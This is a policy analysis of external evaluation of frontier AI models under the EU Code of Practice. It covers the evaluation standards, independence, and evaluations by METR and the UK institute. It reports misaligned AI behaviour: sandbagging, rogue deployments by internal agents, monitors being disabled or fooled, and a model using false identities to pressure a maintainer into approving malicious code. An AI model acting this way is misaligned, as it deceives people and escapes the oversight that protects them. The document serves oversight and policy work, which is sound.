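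The experts delivered the final version on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the official text of the safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, kept outside evaluation as the rule. Outside evaluators only have to evaluate the model, whereas the third draft would have had them assess the systemic risk, which could include judging how likely and severe the harm was.

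The final text also dropped the grace period, the separate exception for derived models, and the option of using an assessor recognised by the AI Office. This version has no drafters' notes, so it is harder to tell who secured these last changes.

| Version | Commitment before release | When a provider could do without an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Sufficient testing by independent experts | No exception in the main clause |
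| Second draft, December 2024 | Outside assessment of risks that the model might increase or the provider could not assess itself | Neither condition applied, or a good-faith search found no qualified assessor |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Outside assessment of every identified systemic risk, from 2 November 2025 | The model was safely derived or similarly safe, or best efforts found no qualified assessor |
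| Final text, July 2025 | Outside evaluation of the model for each systemic risk | The model is similarly safe or safer, or an early search fails to produce a qualified evaluator |

### The standard for every evaluation

Appendix 3 of the Code requires all evaluations, whether by the provider or by outsiders, to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In a test of whether a model can break into a company's network, internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself, so the provider needs enough runs to rule out luck and must make sure that the model did not see the test during training. External validity means that the test network resembles real ones closely enough for the result to apply to them. The result is reproducible if another team gets consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

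A model can also fail a test because the testers didn't give it the right tools or instructions. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full abilities. Testers might give the model more computing time, connect it to other software, or train it further on the task. They must at least match what the relevant attackers could do. If a criminal group could link the model to hacking software and let it try a thousand times, testing it once without tools would understate the danger. Testers must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

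Appendix 3.3 also requires evaluations to test the provider's safeguards, including against people who try to defeat them. The more a decision to release the model depends on a safeguard, the more thorough this testing must be.

Appendix 3.4 covers the evaluators and their resources. A team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, such as biology for biological weapons. Suggested qualifications include a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field. The third draft had required several members of each team to have at least one such qualification. Microsoft wanted the qualifications to be optional, and the final text calls them "indicative".

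The provider must give the team adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal calculations, its raw outputs before they become text, its written reasoning (chain of thought), and the version with the fewest safeguards. The team needs that version because a model that refuses to answer a question about explosives may still be able to answer it. The team also needs relevant information, such as past test results and the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Its computing budget must allow for long runs and repeats, and it needs engineers who can find software faults that make the model look weaker than it is.

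The team must have enough time to design, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. The third draft said only that such a period "could" indicate enough time. The final wording is firmer but doesn't set a minimum, and a provider could argue that a familiar, automated test needs less.

The third draft linked the time allowed to how stable the model was and how closely it resembled the version that would go on sale. Appendix 3.4 drops this safeguard, although developers often keep refining a model until shortly before release. Evaluators who spend twenty days with an early version may learn little about abilities that the model acquires in its last weeks of training.

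### When a provider needs an outsider

Under Appendix 3.5, qualified independent external evaluators must test the model in addition to the provider's own teams. The duty applies separately to each systemic risk. Every signatory must consider at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. A firm that specialises in hacking tests is unlikely to be qualified for all of them, so a provider may need several evaluators.

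Qualified evaluators must have skill and experience in evaluating models, significant expertise in the risk, and suitable information security. If they need to see commercially confidential information, they must agree to protect it. The provider must give them the access, time and other resources described in Appendix 3.4.

A provider may not undermine an external evaluation by storing or analysing the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise the provider could learn the test questions and train the next version to pass them. The rule also makes it harder for a provider to monitor an evaluation in progress and prepare a rebuttal before the evaluators finish.

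Updating a model can require a new external evaluation. If the provider deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier case for safety, it must complete a new full assessment before offering the changed version, though it need not repeat the parts that are still appropriate. A new version with much stronger hacking skills would need a new external evaluation for cyber offence, even if the Act treated it as the same model.

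A provider does not need an outside evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the risk in question. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the provider's own models, and have no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

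The provider then compares the two models. It must foresee no materially different way the new model could cause the harm, and know of no difference between the two that could materially increase the risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, though the provider may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially increase the risk.

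This exception most obviously applies to a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. If the small model is no better at hacking than the flagship, the provider doesn't need an external evaluator to test it for cyber offence. But if further training has made it better at biology, the provider would still need one for biological weapons. A new flagship should rarely qualify, since developers release flagships because they are more capable.

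Models from before July 2025 can serve as references even if they never went through the Code's assessment, which is a weak point. It is also unclear whether a model that relied on the exception can become the reference for the next one. If it can, a series of minor increases could add up to a large one without any external evaluation. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

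The other exception applies when a provider fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying the candidates it identifies. The Code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A provider that uses this exception must consider the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

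This exception addresses a problem if there are too few evaluators. But the provider sets the fee, the dates and the confidentiality terms, which affect who is willing to take the job. The provider must justify the missing evaluation in its Model Report, so the AI Office can question a half-hearted search. It can probably do so only after the model is on sale.

### Can a paid evaluator be independent?

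The Code defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" or its subsidiaries or associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the provider's control, with contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies.

Financial independence under this definition seems to depend on whether the evaluator could withstand losing the client. The definition is unlikely to exclude every evaluator who works for a fee, because the rest of the Code requires providers to supply evaluators with resources and expects the two sides to have a contract. A university laboratory that earns 2% of its income from a developer could publish a damaging result and carry on. It would be difficult to call a small testing company financially independent if it earns 60% of its revenue from the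 same developer, because losing that work might force it to dismiss staff.

The Code sets no percentage, so cases between these two are open to dispute. The testing company could also be operationally dependent without receiving any money, for example if it ran all its work on free computing time from the developer.

Even if the fee does not compromise an evaluator's independence, the contract can, for example by letting the developer rewrite the evaluator's conclusions. A right to remove trade secrets before publication is easier to defend, because the Code protects confidential information, but a developer could abuse it to remove embarrassing results.

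A paid evaluator can therefore meet the definition, but the Code offers little way to check whether it does. The provider must explain its choice of evaluator in the Model Report using the qualification criteria, which cover expertise, security and confidentiality but not independence. The second draft had required providers to justify their choice partly on independence. By contrast, when the Commission appoints its own experts under Article 92, it must consider their recent contracts with providers.

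### External evaluation after release

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, providers must also give an adequate number of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to a model once it is on the market. Evaluators must have access to the marketed version that is most capable with regard to the risk being evaluated, its chain of thought if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider can offer access through an API, on its own premises or hardware, or by letting anyone download the model. It must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators, and may be stricter about who can use the version with the fewest safeguards. Similarly safe or safer models are exempt from this requirement too.

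These evaluators don't depend on a contract to test the model for the provider, and they are better protected than those who test before release. The provider may not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service and not using their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, but the provider can delay publication by no more than 30 business days unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

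Appendix 3.5 contains no equivalent protection for testing before release. The second draft would have guaranteed that evaluators doing this testing could report their results independently, and would have protected them from retaliation, including restrictions on their access to models. In the final Code, evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings, subject to existing confidentiality obligations. A separate passage on company culture lists not retaliating against people who report systemic risks as one example of good practice. Neither provision clearly stops a developer from refusing to hire a critical evaluator again.

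### The Model Report and a release timetable

The Model Report must include any available reports from external evaluators and explain whether and how their input influenced the decision to release the model. It must also describe the access and resources the evaluators had, unless the provider arranges for them to send those details directly to the AI Office.

Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The provider can take up to 15 business days longer if the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the release and describe how the provider reached its decision, but it doesn't have to contain the test results or the evaluators' own reports.

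The example below counts back from a release on Monday 30 November 2026, without adjusting for public holidays. The two weeks for contracts and technical preparation and the one week to consider the results are assumptions. The other periods come from the Code.

| Date | Step | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September to 9 October | Public call for evaluators | 20 business days, the Code's example of an early search |
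| 12 to 23 October | Contracts, security checks and access | Assumption |
| 26 October to 20 November | External evaluation | 20 business days |
| 16 November | Latest date to confirm the provider's framework for managing systemic risks | Two weeks before release |
| 23 to 27 November | The provider considers the results and decides | Assumption |
| 30 November | Release, with the Model Report due | The report is due by the time of release |
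| 21 December | Latest date for a delayed full report | 15 business days after release |

The search for evaluators has to begin 11 weeks before release, and they need a testable model five weeks before release. A provider can search while the model is still in training. If it already works with a suitable evaluator, it can skip the public call, which the Code mentions only as an example.

If the evaluators discovered on 20 November that the model would help an amateur make a nerve agent, the company would have a week under this schedule to strengthen its safeguards and reassess the risk. Under the Code, it may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, so it would probably have to postpone, but the decision is the company's. If it released the model on schedule, the AI Office might not receive the evaluators' report until 21 December, three weeks after customers had started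 using the model.

### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and several smaller European firms. Microsoft signed even though the drafters had not made outside evaluation optional.

Fewer companies than that have to use external evaluators, because the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chairs and vice-chairs drafted it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties, according to their statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the computation threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced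 models.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. It therefore made the same commitment on outside evaluation as the full signatories, but must show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

Meta was not on the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code in September 2026, and neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Article 55 still applies to any models with systemic risk that these companies place on the EU market. The AI Office could cite the Code as evidence of good practice when it judges their evaluations, but the companies have not committed under the Code to let an outsider test a model before release.

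## Since August 2025: how outside evaluation of frontier models works in practice

Since the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, outside evaluators have examined models from at least four large developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some evaluators tested a finished model for a few days before its launch, while others spent weeks inside a company on questions not tied to a particular launch. The Code of Practice calls for a test of each systemic risk before release and gives 20 business days as an example of enough time, but the best-documented tests before release were much shorter.

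### Who has examined which models

METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has examined models from all four developers. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR had access to the developers' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies use them. METR investigated whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

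No product launch prompted this assessment. METR argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of one model at its public release. A company may use a model in its own research long before releasing it, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm from that use.

METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In March 2026 METR reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. In May METR reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

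A review like this can expose a bad argument, but the reviewer depends on the company for most of the measurements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report drew substantially on internal evidence, only some of which the company had shared with METR. The Code, by contrast, requires external evaluators to test the model itself.

Evaluators have published more detailed results on hacking than on most other risks. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, although nobody was actively defending the network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares two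 later OpenAI models. In one set of challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

Evaluators have also tested companies' defences against their own AI. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but METR believes Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, links to an account of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found vulnerabilities. OpenAI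 says it has patched the ones that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this.

| Evaluator | Provider and model | What it examined | Access and time | Relation to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and the UK institute | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The model | Less than a week | Before |
| METR | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, most capable internal models | Risk of rogue deployments | Internal models and non-public information, early 2026 | Not tied to a release |
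| METR | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | The company's report on sabotage | Unredacted report and other materials | Review published in March 2026 |
| UK institute | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | Ten attempts at one simulated attack | Results published in April 2026 |
| METR | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | The model | Access before launch | Before |
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI, internal agents | The company's monitoring | Three weeks inside the company | Not tied to a release |
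| UK institute | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Hacking ability | Cyber safeguards off, four working days | Before |
| METR | Anthropic, the company's research | How far AI speeds up AI research | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Not tied to a release |

None of these evaluations focused on harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must consider. Providers may have commissioned such tests without publishing them, since the full Model Reports go to the AI Office, not the public.

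### The UK institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

The UK institute's work on GPT-6.2 Astra comes close to what the Code describes, because outsiders tested a version of the model for one systemic risk before its release. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the testing ran from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model later that month.

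The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of whether AI models could break into a simulated company network named Zero Energy, which had stronger security than the network Claude Mythos Preview had beaten in April and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

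GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

These figures do not measure what an ordinary customer could do to a real company, because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But switching off the safeguards was appropriate for measuring ability, and such a strong result makes separate tests of the safeguards more important.

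Four days were enough because the institute had already spent five months designing, building and securing the network with SpecterOps, a security firm. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The Code's 20 business days are meant to cover design as well as testing and analysis. An evaluator with a suitable test ready can learn a lot in less time, but one that had to build a network like this would run out of time long before the first run.

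Evaluators also have to repeat the preparation. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that it had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". Two models now succeed in every completed run, so evaluators can no longer use the success rate to tell whether a new model is better than those two, though they can still compare time and cost.

Unlike a private evaluator, a state evaluator can call on the government's own security specialists and doesn't need a developer's fees to survive. However, the UK institute has no powers under the AI Act, so it can't require a company to submit a model or postpone a launch. It published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, after customers had begun using GPT-6.2 Astra.

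Testing can itself create risks. Bot Mutiny also links to a report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities during a UK institute test and used them to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. Evaluators still need to be able to contain a model as well as test it, so fewer organisations are suitable.

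### What deeper access would add

Charnock and colleagues, who give the figure of less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, reviewed published evaluations, existing standards and the research literature to identify the kinds of access evaluators could have. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and combine these into three levels.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information about the model | When the level might be suitable |
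|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Examine the internal calculations in full and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

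When a model refuses a dangerous request, its written reasoning can help an evaluator tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. An evaluator who can train the model further may uncover abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

If the company shares its own test results and methods, outside evaluators can look for what its staff missed instead of repeating their work. Extra time lets the evaluators fix a faulty test and run it again, which makes them less likely to overstate or overlook a danger.

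Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and someone with a version without safeguards could misuse it or leak what they learn. An evaluator that works for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues argue that other industries already manage such risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. A developer can also let evaluators test the model's internals through an API without handing over the model.

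They suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks, since companies often agree to external assessment when the law doesn't require it. But a company that volunteers for testing usually also decides how much access to give. Its willingness to let outsiders send prompts for a week is poor evidence that it would accept white-box access for a month.

The Code requires "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. On that reading, a provider could argue that letting evaluators prompt the model and giving them minimal information is appropriate for some models, although the Code elsewhere mentions internal calculations and raw outputs. Charnock and colleagues expect the standards to change, so access that was adequate in 2026 may not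 remain so.

### Matching the effort to the risk

Charnock and colleagues' scheme is based on proportionality, the idea that an evaluation should be deeper when a model is more dangerous or differs more from its predecessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that auditors' access be proportional to the scope of the audit and the confidence people need to have in the result. Microsoft made a related argument while experts were drafting the Code, asking that a model's additional risk be one of the conditions for encouraging outside assessment. The Code's exception for models that are similarly safe or safer is also based on proportionality.

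The case for proportionality is strongest when evaluators are scarce. A biology specialist who spends a month on a slightly cheaper version of an already tested model can't spend that month on a new flagship. Long tests also delay releases, which is hard to justify if the model can't do anything its predecessor couldn't.

The difficulty is that someone has to estimate how much the model has changed before deciding how closely to examine it. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, and the specialists who built the test had not expected a model to solve it so soon. The same change would have looked smaller on Irregular's medium challenges, where the success rate only doubled.

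Evaluators could deal with this by giving every new model the same quick set of tests and spending more time on those whose results had changed. Under the Code, providers already compare models themselves on lightweight benchmarks before claiming the exception. If an outsider ran those first tests, a company that wanted to avoid a fuller evaluation would no longer decide whether it was necessary.

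### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much deeper access for an assessment published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. It interviewed company staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying it also received forecasts of a future model's performance.

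METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its main conclusion is that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

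One important piece of evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Scores on Anthropic's version had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The benchmark results alone were therefore consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to a very large one.

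METR had evidence beyond the benchmarks, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check whether METR interpreted the redacted evidence correctly.

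Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting if the report could not have been published otherwise. He also supported a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company. In the UK, the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

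Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, midway through the project and before METR had reached a conclusion. This is arguably a more serious limit on outside evaluation than the redactions, because an evaluator can still take a redacted finding into account, while a cancelled check produces no finding.

The Code gives signatories less freedom over an evaluation's scope, because they must cover each systemic risk and report to the AI Office on the evaluators' access. METR's project was voluntary and concerned the company's research as a whole, not a model awaiting release, so it didn't replace the evaluations the Code requires.

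### Independence when the company controls access

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small for the task and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw because of such conflicts of interest.

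METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it received free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who did not have this conflict of interest.

METR has also criticised Anthropic in public more than once. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

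These criticisms make it hard to argue that METR just approves what it sees, but they don't address the point about authority. METR acknowledges that objecting to redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator funded by donations easily passes the Code's test of financial independence, but it may still need a developer's goodwill to do its work. It is unclear whether that amounts to operational dependence.

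Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In the same update, it announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and also named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Neither these criteria nor the Code's definition excludes friendships or a shared office.

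*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about AI risk. Such ties don't show that a test was badly done, but they could lead a government to disregard the results.

The field is small, so roles overlap. METR also provides technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with the UK institute. If the Commission wanted to appoint METR as an independent expert under Article 92, it would have to consider any recent contracts METR had with providers, including the provider it wanted to investigate.

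Brundage and colleagues propose several rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe waiting periods before moving between audit and industry jobs. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States. No authority has that power over external evaluators under the Code.

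They also define four levels of assurance, based on how little the auditor has to take on trust. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies and consider the top two not yet feasible. The best current practice reaches only the first level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, auditors see more internal information and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

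METR's access to internal data at Anthropic was similar in many ways to the second level, but Anthropic could drop a check, which conflicts with the authors' principle that auditors should be able to adjust the scope as problems emerge. Several authors work for organisations that carry out or sell such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain from more demand for them. Their recommendation to expand auditing therefore deserves careful scrutiny, although their low rating of current practice does not favour their employers.

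### What evaluators can measure against

An evaluator who finds that a model can help an amateur build a weapon still needs to know how much help is too much. Signatories of the Code are supposed to settle such questions in a framework, a document setting out how the company will manage systemic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from AI and industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

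The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. An outside evaluator can report how often a model succeeds at a dangerous task, but can't judge whether the company has stayed within its risk limit if the company hasn't defined one. Seven received no credit for involving internal auditors, so those companies may have nobody whose job is to check the information given to outside evaluators.

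Some developers judged their models' risk relative to what competitors had already released. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could gradually weaken standards across the industry. The Code's conditions for reference models reduce that danger but do not remove it.

The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A company with careful practices but a vague framework would therefore score badly. Vagueness still matters, because regulators are supposed to use the framework to hold the company to its commitments. Another limitation is that Stelling and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, took the criteria from earlier work co-written by some of its staff.

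Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, questioning whether outsiders are ready to audit safety claims at all. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model can also do well on a company's alignment tests simply because training has taught it to pass them.

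The objection applies much less to hacking, where a test can establish whether the model got into the network. For loss of control, the evaluator has to judge what a model would do in circumstances that nobody can safely recreate. A good evaluator can still find flaws in a company's argument, as METR did in May, but there is no agreed test for certifying that a model is safe.

### The AI Office's workshop on qualifications

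On 12 June 2026, more than ten months after the duties began, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on what would make an external evaluator qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) gives a tentative date of 15 July and an application deadline of 21 June. The Office wanted the discussion to inform "robust requirements" for the evaluators that providers engage under the Code.

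Applicants needed experience running high-quality evaluations of general-purpose models or a strong record in AI governance. The Office offered a simpler application to members of its Network of Evaluators, which it had formed from consenting participants in workshops in December 2024 and April 2025.

People who test models are well placed to say what qualifications the work requires, but established evaluators could favour those that they already hold and newcomers would struggle to get. Independence requirements pose a similar problem, since a strict limit on income from any one developer would be harder for a small specialist firm to meet than for a large consultancy.

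The workshop was not meant to cover the scientific panel or the independent experts whom the Commission can appoint under Article 92. External evaluators could therefore be held to a different standard of independence from the panel and those experts, even when they examine the same model. If the Commission's test of recent contracts also applied to external evaluators, it would count against almost every organisation with recent experience.

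### How many evaluators the Code would need

No official register shows how many organisations could do this work, and the number of evaluations needed depends on how often providers can use the Code's exceptions. A rough calculation still gives an idea of the scale:

working days needed = providers × major models per provider each year × 4 risks × 20 days

The figures below are only illustrative. The range of 5 to 15 providers comes from the Code's drafters, and the number of models is an assumption. The calculation also assumes that one team works 220 days a year, tests one risk at a time and never waits for the next model.

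| Scenario | Providers | Major models per provider a year | Separate evaluations | Working days | Full-time teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 1 | 20 | 400 | 2 |
| Middle | 10 | 2 | 80 | 1,600 | 8 |
| High | 15 | 3 | 180 | 3,600 | 17 |

Seven organisations are known to have done such work or agreed to do it: METR, the UK institute, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Accenture and Redwood Research. The list is incomplete and some of them may have several teams, so finding eight teams for the middle scenario seems feasible, although no authority has confirmed that any of these organisations is qualified under the Code.

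The average is misleading, however, because evaluators specialise and developers don't space out their launches. If four providers prepared to release flagship models in the same month, they would need 16 teams at once, including four for biological and similar weapons and four for manipulation. A team that tests hacking couldn't do either job. Some providers might then find no qualified evaluator in time and use the Code's exception, even if the same specialists had no work two months later.

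The calculation also leaves out preparation. Zero Energy took five months to build, or about 105 working days. Building one test of that size a year for each of the four risks would add 420 days of work, enough for nearly two more full-time teams, even if all evaluators shared the tests. In return, testing could take much less time. If each evaluation took the four days that the UK institute spent on GPT-6.2 Astra, the 80 evaluations in the middle scenario would take 320 days instead of 1,600.

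Brundage and colleagues call for the number of auditors to grow quickly without a drop in quality, and suggest that specialists form consortia when no single organisation has all the expertise needed. A consortium could also share tests and move staff between launches. But if most qualified evaluators joined the same consortium and it rejected a provider's terms, that provider might have nobody else to ask.

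## November 2025 to July 2026: why the high-risk checks were postponed

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. From that date, a company selling facial recognition would have needed a notified body's certificate unless it could rely on harmonised standards. The standards were unfinished, and most member states had not set up the authorities that designate notified bodies. Parliament and the Council adopted an amended version as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

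### How an organisation becomes a notified body

An organisation can't issue certificates under the Act until the member state where it is based has designated it. The government must first appoint a notifying authority, and the organisation then applies to that authority.

Most applicants will want accreditation before they apply. Each member state has a national accreditation body, which examines whether a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial enough for a particular kind of work. An applicant submits its accreditation certificate to the notifying authority, or other documentary evidence if it has no certificate (Article 29, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text). Accreditation makes an application easier to approve, but the notifying authority still makes the decision.

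The applicant must be independent of the providers it assesses and of their competitors. It must not help design or market the systems, and it needs enough staff who understand the relevant technology. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence. If nobody objects, the organisation can start work as a notified body.

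Each notified body is designated to assess only particular types of AI, so the European Union's amending regulation introduced a set of codes in July 2026 for describing those types. To assess software that searches stadium footage for faces, a body would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for systems that process images and video. Separate codes cover emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, each of the product laws in Annex I, and technologies such as generative AI. Until July, even a member state with a working notifying authority had no common list for describing what a notified body was competent to assess.

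The Act's rules on designating notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025. The original timetable therefore left one year for member states to designate these bodies and for the bodies to assess the first systems.

### Most member states missed the first step

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities. The European Commission's *Article 70* also requires them to give the authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. A week before the deadline, the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule and many had announced nothing. Ireland was an exception. Euronews (2025) reported in September that Ireland had designated some 15 authorities and described itself as one of the few countries fully ready to enforce the rules.

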